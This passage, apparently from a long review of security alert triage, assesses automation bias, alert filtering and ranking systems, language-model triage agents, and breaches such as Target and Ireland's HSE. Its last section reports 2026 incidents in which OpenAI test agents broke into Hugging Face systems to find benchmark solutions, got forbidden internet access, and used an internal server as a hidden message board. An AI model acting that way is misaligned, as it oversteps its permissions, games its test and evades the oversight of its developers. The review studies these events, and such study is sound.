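Many of Bono's participants followed the wrong verdict, even though they were professionals whose pay depended on speed and accuracy. This is notable because automation bias is often weaker among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of the bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while the four that found no evidence all used experts on tasks from their own fields.

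An experiment can measure the bias more directly by recording each person's judgment before and after the advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, counts cases in which someone's correct first estimate became wrong after an incorrect AI prediction. This count excludes people who would have made the mistake anyway.

None of this quite tests what people do when a detector is silent, because Bono's agent displayed a verdict on every email. The actual product closes emails it judges harmless without showing them to analysts. Analysts in Bono's trial caught 54% of the planted misses, and automatic closing would have caught none. Bono nevertheless argues that reviewing these emails has little benefit, since analysts mostly agree with the agent. At about two minutes per email, analysts needed more than an hour for each malicious email they caught when one in 20 dismissed emails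 was malicious. If only one in 2,000 were malicious, each catch would take more than 100 hours, even if analysts stayed just as alert.

How the software explains its advice may matter too. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2026) had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students judge 16 alerts each, with four kinds of explanation. Participants were right 65% of the time when they saw only the AI's confidence score, and 82% when they could also open a written rationale. Novices sometimes accepted written rationales uncritically. No one judged alerts without advice, so the study can't show whether the advice helped. The paper also doesn't give separate results for cases where the advice was wrong. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls for larger studies in real security operations centers.

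People respond to confidence scores. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer diagnosis, found that low scores reduced trust in the AI and agreement with it, and slowed decisions. That is useful if the scores are low when the AI is wrong.

### Simulated analysts

Some papers that seem to describe analysts' behavior involved no analysts. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, report that misleading confidence scores greatly increase missed attacks. In their simulation, the misleading condition raises the software's minimum score for escalating an alert from 0.5 to 0.7. With one of their two models, missed attacks rose from 23,693 to 32,490, and with the other they hardly changed. The simulation shows what would happen if analysts followed that rule, but not whether they do.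 Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 people to find out.

*ContextBuddy* (2025) similarly tests an AI assistant with simulated analysts, which accept its suggestions only when their own confidence is below a set level. Programmers choose that level, so the test doesn't measure how willing a tired person is to accept advice. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security practitioners ranked overreliance on language models as a greater concern than the models' false statements. The researchers propose an experiment in which senior and junior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help.

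### What a short session leaves out

Random assignment lets an experiment show that a change in the alerts caused a change in behavior, which interviews and logs rarely can. Experiments are much weaker evidence of how many attacks a working SOC misses, mainly because attacks are far more common in experiments than in real work. At NCSA, about one alert in 10,000 came from a true attack. A participant would have to judge about 70,000 alerts to see seven true attacks at that rate, which would take ten working weeks at 21 seconds per alert. Researchers make attacks common so that they can finish the experiment, but this probably makes people look better at catching them.

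Short sessions also can't show effects that build up over months, such as burnout. Layman and Roden's participants spent less than an hour in the laboratory and received the same reward however well they did. Bono paid participants who worked in good faith between $35 and $85, depending on performance, but nobody risked losing a job or causing a real breach.

Using novices is a weakness, though many real tier 1 analysts are fairly new to the work. Hiring experts doesn't entirely solve the problem, because they are also unfamiliar with a network invented for an experiment. An experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, also cited by Layman and Roden, found that knowledge of the particular network affected accuracy more than general expertise did.

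### Fewer alerts or better alerts

Reducing the number of alerts and improving their precision are different remedies. Suppose a queue has 200 alerts, four of them for real attacks. If the SOC drops half the alerts at random, analysts have half as much work, but they lose about two of the real attacks and precision stays at about 2%. If the SOC instead rewrites its rules to remove 100 false alarms, the work is also halved, but all four real attacks remain in the queue and precision doubles to 4%.

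Both groups in Layman and Roden's experiment judged the same number of alerts, so it tested the effect of alert quality but not of a shorter queue. Bono attributes about 83% of his agent's gain in speed to prioritizing the queue, and 17% to its verdicts and explanations. But the shorter queue also had a higher proportion of malicious emails. On the original emails, the agent would have removed all 82 harmless ones and left the 11 malicious ones, so analysts would have found attacks much faster even if they had worked as before.

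The right remedy depends on the cause. A shorter queue helps analysts who run out of time, and removing repeated messages may reduce habituation even if every message is true. Neither does much to reduce distrust or the low-prevalence effect if the share of real attacks stays the same. Better precision should reduce both, but it could make automation bias worse, because analysts have more reason to trust software that is usually right.

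## Trials of tuning and automated triage

Every method of shortening the queue removes alerts that nobody will then read, and some of them may belong to attacks. A trial should therefore report both the share of all alerts it removed and the share of attack alerts it removed. The first is easy to count, but the second requires knowing which of the removed alerts came from attacks, and the trials differ most in how they determined this.

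### Hiding alerts and rewriting rules

The simplest remedy is a suppression rule, which tells the SIEM to hide certain alerts. Suppose a company's approved scanner sets off 500 scanning alerts every Sunday night. The SOC could hide all scanning alerts, only those from the scanner's address, or only those from that address on Sunday nights. All three rules remove the 500 alerts, but the first also hides every intruder's scans, and the second hides the scans of anyone who takes over the scanner. The third hides those scans only on Sunday nights, but someone has to update it whenever the schedule changes.

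Ndichu and colleagues warn that blanket suppression creates blind spots that a skilled attacker can exploit. Software can also learn which alerts to hide. According to their survey, such filters typically aim to hide as many alerts as possible while wrongly hiding less than 2% of the malicious ones. Ban, who co-wrote the survey, and others tested one system on a company's logs. It cut false positives by 53%, but they didn't follow its performance over time. That is a serious gap, because an exception that is safe at first may hide something else a few months later.

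Another approach, risk-based alerting, gives each account or machine points for suspicious events and alerts an analyst only when the total passes a threshold. Vendors report large reductions in alert volume, but Ndichu and colleagues found little peer-reviewed evaluation of the commercial products. An intruder who does only one or two suspicious things could stay below the threshold.

An analyst at the commercial SOC that Teuwen and colleagues studied rewrote a noisy rule. Rewriting a rule is usually safer than hiding its alerts, because the new version can still fire when an attack succeeds. The SOC mostly loses warnings of failed attempts.

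### One verdict for many alerts

Software can also combine related alerts into a single case. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites the argument that this saves work and can reveal threats whose individual alerts look harmless. DeepCASE, a well-known system of this kind, looks at the events that preceded each alert on the same machine and groups alerts with similar histories. An analyst labels each group, and DeepCASE applies the label to later alerts that match. Its developers reported that it reduced workload by about 90%. However, if an analyst wrongly labels a group as harmless, DeepCASE also closes later alerts that match.

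Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, compared DeepCASE with their own system on simulated attacks. DeepCASE failed to flag 33% of the attack alerts. Most of these were alerts it had left unlabeled, often because they resembled no existing group. In practice an analyst would receive the unlabeled alerts, and excluding them, DeepCASE missed only about 7%. But about three quarters of the unlabeled alerts came from attacks, so a SOC that closed them without review would have discarded mostly attack alerts.

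### Ranking by rare chains of events

Ranking keeps every alert but changes which ones analysts see first. *NODOZE* (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) ranked alerts by how unusual the surrounding events were. In the paper's example, a front-desk employee downloads malware disguised as a PDF reader, and the malware connects to other machines in the company. Later, a technician runs a diagnostic script on the same computer, and the script's results end up on another machine. Both connections raise alerts that look much alike.

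NODOZE traces each alert back to the events that led to it and forward to the events that followed. It scores each step by how often that step has happened in the company before, then combines the scores along each chain. For example, a technician's script and a piece of malware both triggered alerts. The script ran common diagnostic commands, but the malware made the print service start a program that read and wrote many files, which had never happened at the company. NODOZE therefore ranks the malware's alert far above the technician's.

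Hassan and colleagues tested NODOZE on 191 computers in daily use at NEC Labs America. Over five days, a commercial detector raised 364 alerts, 50 of them from attacks the researchers had staged. With a cutoff that kept all 50, NODOZE removed 84% of the 314 false alarms. An analyst would have had about 100 alerts left, half of them from the staged attacks.

The researchers set the cutoff using the same alerts they tested it on, so the lack of missed attacks is little evidence of how it would perform on the next week's attacks. An attack that scored slightly lower would have fallen below the cutoff. The reported saving of 90 hours of work is an estimate that assumes each false alarm takes 20 minutes.

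Like a baseline, ranking by rarity is most likely to miss intruders who use ordinary tools in ordinary ways. Hassan and colleagues argue that renaming malware "Notepad" won't fool NODOZE, because the chain still shows how the program started and what it did. NODOZE also counts each event at most once per machine per day, which gives some protection against intruders who repeat an odd event to make it look normal. Oliver, Batta and colleagues (2024) point out in *Carbon Filter* that tracing events this way can also be slow, taking over a minute per alert.

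A bad ranking of alerts can be worse than none. *CT0* (2026) describes a model that ranked groups of simulated alerts using little more than the name of the rule and a rough count. An analyst with time for only the top quarter of its ranking would have seen 6.0% of the groups that contained attacks. She would have seen about 25% by opening groups at random, and 42.4% by starting with the groups that had the most alerts. Sorting by volume probably worked because the simulated attacks set off many alerts. It would have put the Bitcoin miner at NCSA, which raised a single alert, near the bottom.

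### Learning from analysts' decisions

AACT, the system that Turcotte and colleagues compared with DeepCASE, copies the decisions of analysts at Sophos, a security company that monitors many customers' networks. Its design assumes that analysts' past decisions on similar alerts predict their decision on a new one.

For each alert, AACT calculates how often analysts investigated alerts of the same type over the past day, week and month, both at that customer and across all customers. It does the same for the users and machines named in the alert, and checks how long ago that type of alert last appeared. A model trained on past decisions then estimates the probability that an analyst would investigate. If the probability is below a threshold, AACT closes the alert.

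Suppose analysts at Dana's company have closed 98 of the last 100 alerts about logins at odd hours. The next such alert will tend to get a low score, but the score will be higher if the alert involves Dana's laptop and an analyst started investigating that laptop this morning.

The researchers' dataset contained 1.2 million alerts from six months, about 162,000 of which analysts had investigated. In live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts over six months and closed 61% of them. To estimate what it had missed, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would have closed. Turcotte and colleagues estimated that AACT wrongly closed 1.36% of the alerts that deserved investigation, or less than one alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the events behind the wrongly closed alerts had also set off other alerts, so the attack could still be detected.

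The trial was large and took place in a working SOC, so it is strong evidence that AACT can reproduce its analysts' decisions. It is weaker evidence about whether AACT misses attacks, because an alert counted as wrongly closed only if an analyst thought it deserved investigation.

### Copied mistakes and familiar attacks

Suppose attacks raise 1,000 alerts, and analysts would investigate 800 of them and wrongly close the other 200. A system that copies the analysts closes the same 200, plus 1.36% of the 800, or about 11. Its miss rate measured against the analysts' decisions is 1.36%, but it misses 211 of the 1,000 alerts, or 21%. Sending a sample of its closures to the same analysts wouldn't reveal the 200 shared misses, because they would close those alerts again.

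Sophos removes AACT's own closures from the training data so that the model isn't trained on its own decisions, but it can still learn from the decisions of tired analysts. If analysts start closing login alerts unread, the recent investigation rate for those alerts falls. AACT updates its counts within five minutes, so it may soon close such alerts before anyone sees them.

Staged attacks avoid this problem because the researchers know which alerts the attacks triggered. But the test then covers only attacks the researchers thought of and knew how to carry out. NODOZE ranked all 50 staged attacks above the cutoff, but this is little evidence of how it would rank alerts from an intruder whose methods nobody at NEC Labs imitated.

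Ndichu and colleagues list 11 representative studies on linking alerts into attacks, nine of which relied on one family of datasets from DARPA. Their survey lists no public dataset that combines analysts' verdicts with records of how they investigated, details of the organization, and at least six months of alerts. Studies of alert filters in live use seldom report defenses against attackers who try to fool the filter.

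### Language models as triage analysts

Besides scoring an alert, a language model can read the evidence and give reasons for its verdict, as the models that monitor AI agents do. With access to the SIEM, it can also search for more evidence. Some early tests were very small. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports a test on six invented alerts in which a language model achieved perfect precision and recall, while a set of fixed rules had a recall of 75%. With six alerts, a recall of 75% must mean the rules caught three of the four they should have caught, so the model caught one more.

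*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) divides the investigation among several AI agents. One agent manages the process, and another decides which of seven procedures, such as those for impossible travel or new user accounts, fit the alert. Specialized agents then follow the chosen procedures and query the company's records. A final agent compares their findings and writes a report. If any procedure calls for escalation, CORTEX escalates the alert.

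The researchers had collected several thousand investigations from working SOCs, and they compared CORTEX with two simpler systems on a test set drawn from these:

| System | F1 on alerts that needed action | Reported false positive rate | Median time per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model without tools | 0.61 | 29.8% | 28 seconds |
| One model with the same tools | 0.66 | 24.9% | 45 seconds |
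| CORTEX | 0.78 | 14.2% | 152 seconds |

F1 combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*) in one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). CORTEX clearly improved on the other two systems, but the main results don't give recall separately, and an F1 of 0.78 doesn't show how many attacks it missed. That score could come from perfect recall and 64% precision, or from perfect precision and 64% recall, in which case CORTEX would have missed more than a third of the alerts that needed action.

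The 14.2% false positive rate could measure either wasted work or missed threats. Wei and colleagues define it as a rate among alerts that a system judged non-actionable, which, taken literally, describes alerts wrongly dismissed. "False positive" normally refers to harmless alerts wrongly flagged. The labels come from analysts' verdicts, so a threat that CORTEX caught and the analysts missed wouldn't count in its favor. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a security vendor.

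### Where the models' investigations fail

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) examined missed attacks directly in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of simulated activity through a SIEM and gave a language model 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. The model could search the logs surrounding each alert before dismissing or escalating it.

The trial compared five common ways of organizing the model's work. In the simplest, Direct-Prompt, the model can run a few searches before it has to decide. In ReAct, it uses the result of each search to choose the next. Of the other three, one takes a majority vote of several investigations, another has the model review its own decision, and the third has it write and answer checking questions. Direct-Prompt did best, but all five missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, and the worst missed 70.2%.

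Many of the misses followed searches that found nothing:

| Approach | Attacks dismissed when every search came back empty | Attacks dismissed when at least one search found records |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 80.0% | 27.6% |
| ReAct | 98.6% | 30.3% |
| Self-Refine (reviews its own decision) | 96.2% | 37.6% |

The models often treated an empty search result as a sign that all was well, though it may only mean that they searched for the wrong address or the wrong ten-minute window. The figures don't prove that empty results caused the dismissals, since some attacks may be harder to investigate. But the models dismissed harmless alerts at almost the same rate whether or not a search found records.

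Self-review made the model's decisions less accurate. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and the version with checking questions corrected 25 but changed 132 right ones to wrong. In most of Self-Refine's reversals, the model had found no new records and only reinterpreted what it already had.

The models also searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating one. This is a poor use of effort, because an analyst can correct a wrong escalation, while a wrong dismissal may end the investigation for good.

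Tsegai and colleagues then built a system called AIDA to address these failures. One agent gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides. AIDA may dismiss an alert only if it finds evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly enough. On the same alerts, it missed 3.1% of attacks and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

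The debate between agents doesn't seem to explain the fall in missed attacks. In the main test, the deciding agent overturned 31 proposed verdicts, all on alerts that were false alarms. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the first agent working alone caught the same share of attacks as the full system, about 93%, while using less than a fifth as much text. The second and third agents mainly saved analysts from false alarms. Most of the gain in attacks caught probably came from how the first agent gathered and recorded evidence.

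The 3.1% also depends heavily on which attacks were in the test. Of the 225 attack alerts, 220 came from two kinds of noisy website scanning. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two in which the intruder gained extra permissions. Tsegai and colleagues rightly say these groups are too small to support conclusions, but the groups include the attacks a SOC would most want to catch.

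Two detection rules raised 220 of the attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Escalating only the alerts from those two rules would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA did. Nobody could have known this in advance, but it means a high score on these alerts doesn't require much skill at investigation. The alerts come from the same family of simulations that Turcotte and colleagues used for the comparison with DeepCASE, and that *CT0* used for its ranking trial.

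AIDA did well on a second simulation with more varied attacks, where it missed one of 20 attack alerts. The main model was GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, so newer models may avoid some of the failures that Tsegai and colleagues found.

AIDA's record on harmless alerts is promising. It escalated 12 of 1,022, or about 1.2%. At that rate, it would escalate about 160 of the 13,800 alerts a day that remained at NCSA after automatic blocking. Two analysts could review those 160 in a day, though nearly all would still be false alarms. Running AIDA on every alert would cost about $1,500 a day at the price Tsegai and colleagues report. A real network might also produce kinds of harmless activity that the simulation lacked.

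### Rereading closed alerts and planting attacks

A SOC can check closed alerts, whether a person or software closed them, by having someone review a sample again. Sophos draws equally from each type of alert so that a few common types don't take up the whole sample. The check is most useful if the second reviewer has more time than the first and doesn't know the original verdict. Otherwise, automation bias or deference to a colleague may lead the reviewer to repeat a mistake.

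Sampling works well when errors are fairly common but takes an enormous amount of reading when they are rare. If a reviewer rereads *n* randomly chosen closed alerts and finds no attacks, the true share of attacks is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). After 300 alerts, that limit is 1%, which would still allow 80 missed attack alerts a day at a SOC that closes 8,000 a day. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would require rereading 30,000 alerts, which would take 2,500 hours at five minutes each.

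Planting test cases takes less work. The SOC adds simulated attacks to the queue without telling the analysts and counts how many they catch. If they catch 32 of 40, recall for that kind of attack is probably between 65% and 90%. The SOC already knows which alerts are simulated attacks, so it doesn't have to rely on an analyst's verdict, which avoids the circularity in AACT's trial. If the SOC stages the attack on the network itself, it can also check whether the logs, detection rules and automatic filters let the attack reach an analyst.

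These tests have the same weakness as NODOZE's staged attacks, since a SOC can plant only the kinds of attack it knows about. Analysts may also learn to recognize the tests. If they know that tests are coming, they may work more carefully than usual, which is good for security but makes the results overstate their normal performance.

Planted cases can reveal errors that don't show up in ordinary results, as the planted misses in Bono's phishing trial did. There is less evidence that planting cases helps a working SOC catch more intruders. Ndichu and colleagues cite SAIBERSOC, a method for injecting simulated attacks into a SOC, among work that found analysts were more consistent when they followed a set structure for investigations. That supports using planted attacks to compare ways of working, but it doesn't show that planting attacks makes analysts more vigilant.

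## Breaches in which an alert was dismissed or a baseline caught the intruder

After some breaches, investigators publish enough detail to trace an alert from the log to the person who judged it. This is partly possible for five well-known breaches between 2013 and 2023, although there is often little public evidence of why people ignored an alert.

### Target, 2013

Intruders stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target in the weeks before Christmas 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) reconstructs the theft from press articles and outside analyses of the malware. The intruders entered the network on 12 November, reportedly with a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor that billed Target online. They infected the tills with malware that copied card numbers from memory as customers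 paid. On 30 November they installed a second program on one of Target's servers to send the numbers out.

Symantec's antivirus flagged malicious behavior on that server around 28 November. A detection system from the security company FireEye raised an urgent alert when the second program arrived, and more alerts when the intruders updated it on the night of 2 December. The first FireEye alert came about two days before any card numbers left the network. The FireEye system could have deleted the program automatically, but Target hadn't enabled that feature.

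*Bloomberg Businessweek*, the committee's main source on the alerts, reported that a monitoring team in Bangalore saw them and told the security team in Minneapolis. Target said in March 2014 that its staff had evaluated some of the activity and decided it didn't need immediate follow-up. The intruders sent card numbers out during the day, when the network was busy. Target learned of the theft from the US Justice Department on 12 December, 12 days after the first FireEye alert.

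It's still unclear why Target's staff decided not to act on the FireEye alert. It had the generic name "malware.binary", with no reference to tills or card numbers. The Senate Commerce Committee suggests that staff could have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often, but gives no figure for how often it did. Wei and colleagues nevertheless cite Target as an example of alert fatigue, based on two press articles. The articles support the claim that people received warnings and didn't act on them, but without a count of the team's other alerts that week, nobody outside Target can tell whether the number of alerts was the reason.

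### Ireland's health service, 2021

There is much better evidence on the ransomware attack that shut down the computers of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) on 14 May 2021. The HSE's board commissioned a review from an accounting and consulting firm, published as PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). The attack began on 18 March, when an employee opened a malicious spreadsheet attached to an email. The intruder was on the network for eight weeks before running the ransomware, and set off alerts several times:

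| Date | What someone or something detected | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Antivirus software detected two tools common in ransomware attacks on the first infected computer | The software was set to monitor only, so it blocked nothing, and nobody investigated |
| 7 May | Antivirus software detected one of the tools, Cobalt Strike, on six HSE servers | No proper response |
| 10 May | A hospital ("Hospital C") asked its security provider about Cobalt Strike alerts | The provider said the risk was low |
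| 12 May | The HSE's security provider emailed about alerts on two servers and asked for a full scan | The HSE ran the scans |
| 12 May | Another hospital ("Hospital A") reported malicious activity to the HSE | The HSE investigated and blamed Hospital A |
| 13 May | The HSE's provider reported threats on at least 16 machines that nobody had dealt with | The security team asked for the servers to be restarted |

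The ransomware ran at about one in the morning on 14 May, 44 days after the first detection and seven days after the detections on the six servers. It encrypted at least 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. Hospitals went back to pen and paper, and recovery took more than four months.

Several of these responses were based on factual mistakes. Hospital C's provider called the risk low because it believed the antivirus software had dealt with the threat, but the software had failed to quarantine the malicious files. Hospital A had asked the HSE about two internet addresses. The HSE found that they belonged to its own servers, but concluded that Hospital A was the source of the attack, when the attack was going from the HSE to Hospital A. Restarting a server may stop a program that exists only in memory, but an intruder who has stolen administrators' accounts still has them.

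A briefing from HHS, the US health department, lists the neglected alerts of 7 May alongside the intruder's "noisy" behavior, which suggests that anyone looking could have seen the evidence. Alert fatigue explains little of why it was missed, because hardly anyone at the HSE had the job of looking. The HSE had about 15 full-time security staff, two of them students, for more than 70,000 devices. No one watched the antivirus software around the clock, and PwC found no trained analysts, inside the HSE or at an outside SOC, who could investigate its alerts and connect them.

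Two other organizations stopped the same attack. Hospital A hired incident responders on 12 May, reset 4,500 passwords and changed its firewall. Ireland's Department of Health heard from its security provider on 13 May, called the National Cyber Security Centre, and had EDR software installed on most of its machines before the ransomware ran. The software blocked the ransomware on nearly all of them. Both treated an alert as a possible sign of an intruder elsewhere on the network, while the HSE mostly dealt with the machine named in the alert.

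### Two poisoned software updates

Attackers can also hide malicious code in an update from a company that the victim trusts. The update then carries the company's genuine digital signature, which is normally good evidence that a program is safe.

In March 2023, attackers compromised the desktop app of 3CX, which makes phone software for businesses. From about 22 March, SentinelOne's security software began flagging the app for its behavior after launch. Customers asked about the alerts on 3CX's forum, where many people took them for false positives. CrowdStrike publicly reported that the app was malicious on 29 March, about a week after the alerts began, and 3CX confirmed it the next day.

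The false positive theory was reasonable at first. The app came from the right company with a valid signature, and security products sometimes flag a harmless program after an update. Many customers got the same alert at once, but either a false positive or a poisoned update could cause that, so the number of complaints couldn't settle the matter. Someone had to examine what the app was doing, such as which servers it contacted and whether a phone program had any reason to contact them.

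The earlier attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, raised hardly any alarms. Between March and June 2020, SolarWinds unknowingly sent out signed updates containing a back door, and as many as 18,000 customers installed them. No known detection signature matched the new code. The back door stayed dormant for up to two weeks before contacting its operators, and then disguised its messages as the software's ordinary traffic. A baseline built during those two weeks would have flagged nothing unusual.

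FireEye, the company whose product had flagged the malware at Target, found the back door in December 2020 after someone broke into its own network. Kevin Mandia, then its chief executive, later said the investigation started when security staff noticed that an employee who appeared to be logging in as usual had two phones registered for login codes. They called the employee, who said the second phone belonged to someone else. Investigators then traced the break-in from the stolen account to the SolarWinds update, about nine months after the first customers had received it.

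The sign of trouble was a small departure from what was normal for one account, and it had an obvious innocent explanation, since people often buy new phones. Dana's analyst faced a similar choice over the login at three in the morning. FireEye settled the question with a phone call, which takes little effort as long as there are few enough such alerts to call about each one.

### The theft of government email, 2023

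The State Department's discovery of intruders in its email is the clearest example among the five cases of a custom rule working. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government body that investigated major security incidents, based its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) on interviews with 20 organizations, including Microsoft and several victims. The intruders, a group with ties to China, had stolen a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens. A token shows a server that a user has already logged in, so by forging tokens the group could read email without a password or malware on the victim's computers.

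Microsoft's email service records access to messages in a log called MailItemsAccessed, which the State Department could read because it paid for a premium license. Its SOC had written a rule for the log, called "Big Yellow Taxi". In an advisory that July, CISA said an unnamed agency, evidently the State Department, had found that an application that didn't normally read mail there was reading it. The rule thus depended on a simple baseline of which applications opened mailboxes.

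On 15 June 2023 the SOC noticed anomalies in access to its mail systems, and the next day the rule raised several alerts. The alerts could have had an innocent cause, and the same rule had raised false alarms before. The analysts rated them as moderate but investigated anyway, and contacted Microsoft the same day. They would have missed the intrusion if they had opened only alerts rated as severe. By 19 June they knew that the intruder had been in six accounts, some belonging to people preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing.

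Microsoft's investigators at first wrongly assumed that the intruders had used stolen passwords or infected devices, and didn't discover the forged tokens until 26 June. The intruders had been reading mail since at least 15 May. They may have started earlier, but the logs that would show this had been kept for only 30 days. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and got into mailboxes at 22 organizations.

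The Cyber Safety Review Board lists Microsoft's failure to detect the theft on its own among its main criticisms. Microsoft had meant to retire the stolen key in 2021, but had no automatic warning about old keys still in use. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a programming flaw let it open government mailboxes. Microsoft could have detected this without a baseline, by specifying which accounts each key was for and raising an alert whenever a consumer key opened a business or government mailbox.

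### Where detection failed

These breaches went undetected, or continued after someone had detected them, for different reasons:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Nothing logged | Microsoft has no log showing how the intruders got its signing key |
| Logged, but nothing flagged | The SolarWinds update, at nearly all the customers that installed it |
| Flagged, but apparently unread | The HSE's antivirus detection of 31 March |
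| Read, but misjudged | The 3CX alerts; Hospital C's alerts; Target's, by its own account |
| Judged rightly, but not acted on | The warnings that the HSE's security provider and Hospital A sent to the HSE |

Alert fatigue can explain only alerts that nobody read or that someone misjudged, and only if there is evidence that the person had too many alerts or had learned to distrust them. Target may be such a case. At the HSE, the main causes on record are missing staff and wrong information. The 3CX customers had a good general reason to trust a signed program, and the same reason would have misled a rested analyst with no other alerts to review.

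Detection can also fail at different steps for different victims of the same intrusion. The State Department had the mailbox log and a rule to search it. An organization with Microsoft's cheaper license couldn't see that log, so its analysts couldn't write the rule. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies include such logs at no extra charge.

Missing logs remain a problem. The executive edition of Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) warns about hypervisors, the software that lets one physical machine run many virtual ones. Hypervisors often can't run EDR. An intruder who controls one can copy the virtual disk of the server that holds a company's accounts without logging in to the server, so the monitor there records nothing and better triage wouldn't help. Mandiant recommends collecting logs from the hypervisors themselves and raising an alert when any machine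 unexpectedly stops sending logs.

### What breach reports leave out

The analyst on duty doesn't know which alert will matter, as investigators do after a breach. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes a press article which says that FireEye's alarms should have been "impossible to miss", but that judgement relies on hindsight, because it concerns two dates picked out of a log after the theft. On 30 November the same alarms had a generic name and were in a queue whose length nobody has published.

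Psychologists call this hindsight bias. In experiments published in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff had people read about historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas, and estimate how likely each possible outcome had been. Those who were told the actual outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't, even though they were supposed to ignore it. A reader of a breach report also knows the outcome. A fairer test would mix the Target alert back in with the others from that day and ask analysts who don't know the story to rank them.

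Breach reports also leave out the similar alerts that people rightly closed. Suppose security products flag 500 harmless signed updates for each poisoned one. A customer who dismisses all these alerts is right 500 times out of 501, but only the one mistake leads to a report. A wrong decision in a report is therefore weak evidence that the analyst was careless or that the usual way of handling such alerts was bad. Dismissing them all could still be a bad policy, because one poisoned update can cost more than 500 investigations.

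Catching an intruder also doesn't prove that a rule is worth copying. Big Yellow Taxi caught Chinese spies, but other organizations deciding whether to copy it would need to know how many false alarms it had raised before June 2023 and how long each one took to check. If there were ten, the rule was well worth the time spent checking them. If there were several a day, most SOCs would probably have turned it off, as they commonly do with noisy rules.

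Organizations rarely publish accounts of attacks they stopped. The public knows what Hospital A and Ireland's Department of Health did only because the same intruder succeeded at the HSE and a review followed. When an analyst elsewhere prevents an incident by reading an antivirus alert, disconnecting the machine and resetting the passwords, nobody investigates. A collection of famous breaches therefore greatly overrepresents bad decisions and can't show how often analysts make them.

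The investigators also depend on what the victims tell them. The Senate Commerce Committee published its analysis before Target had finished its forensic work. Its sources disagreed about how sophisticated the malware was. A McAfee executive called it "absolutely unsophisticated", while a US Homeland Security official called it "incredibly sophisticated". PwC had more than 2,500 documents and records and spoke to over 190 people, but it relied on another firm's forensic findings without repeating the analysis.

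In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the intruders had got the signing key, from a file saved when a system crashed. By November it had told the Cyber Safety Review Board that it had found no such file containing the key, but it did not correct the public statement until March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Without an outside investigator, the original statement might have stood much longer.

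### How victims find out

The Justice Department told Target about its breach, and a customer told Microsoft. Many victims still learn of a breach from someone else. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 34% of victims first learned of the intrusion from an outside organization and 14% from the attackers. The other 52% found the first evidence themselves, up from 43% in 2024.

Ransomware affects these figures because its operators have to announce themselves to get paid. In ransomware cases, attackers told 44% of victims about the breach, outsiders told 15%, and 41% of victims found out for themselves. Attackers accounted for 14% of notifications overall, so ransomware made up at most about a third of all cases. Leaving ransomware out, outsiders must have told between 34% and 43% of victims. Outsiders therefore discover intruders who want to stay hidden more often than the ransomware figures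 alone suggest.

An attack on a shared supplier can also raise the share of victims who learn of their breach from an outsider, even when no SOC has done badly. In the government email theft, the State Department found the intruders itself. Microsoft then had to tell most of the other victims, because only Microsoft could see that they had been attacked. The Commerce Department heard on 23 June, a week after the State Department called Microsoft.

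Mandiant's percentages cover only organizations that it investigated. A company whose analysts catch an intruder within the hour may never need to hire an outside firm, and a company that never learns of its intruder has nothing to investigate. Omitting the first group understates how well victims detect intrusions, and omitting the second overstates it. The 52% also includes any evidence the organization found itself, whether through an alert or because an employee noticed a slow server.

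## Incidents of 2026 in which AI agents' actions were logged but missed or misjudged

In the summer of 2026, the American AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into other organizations' systems. After most break-ins, investigators have to work out what the intruder did from the traces left behind, but a company running an AI agent may also have the agent's transcript. Both companies had records of their agents' actions, yet OpenAI took more than a week to connect its agents to a break-in, and Anthropic took up to seven months.

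### OpenAI's four signals

Between 11 and 13 July, agents built on OpenAI's models got into parts of the systems behind Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. They were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents went to Hugging Face because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their tasks.

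The trouble began months earlier on Artifactory, an internal server that supplied agents with software packages. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note there asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own, and the agents ended up using the server as a message board, which nobody at OpenAI had planned.

OpenAI had four signals that something was wrong before it shut the test down:

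| Date | Signal | Kind of signal | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | People noticed it | None that OpenAI describes |
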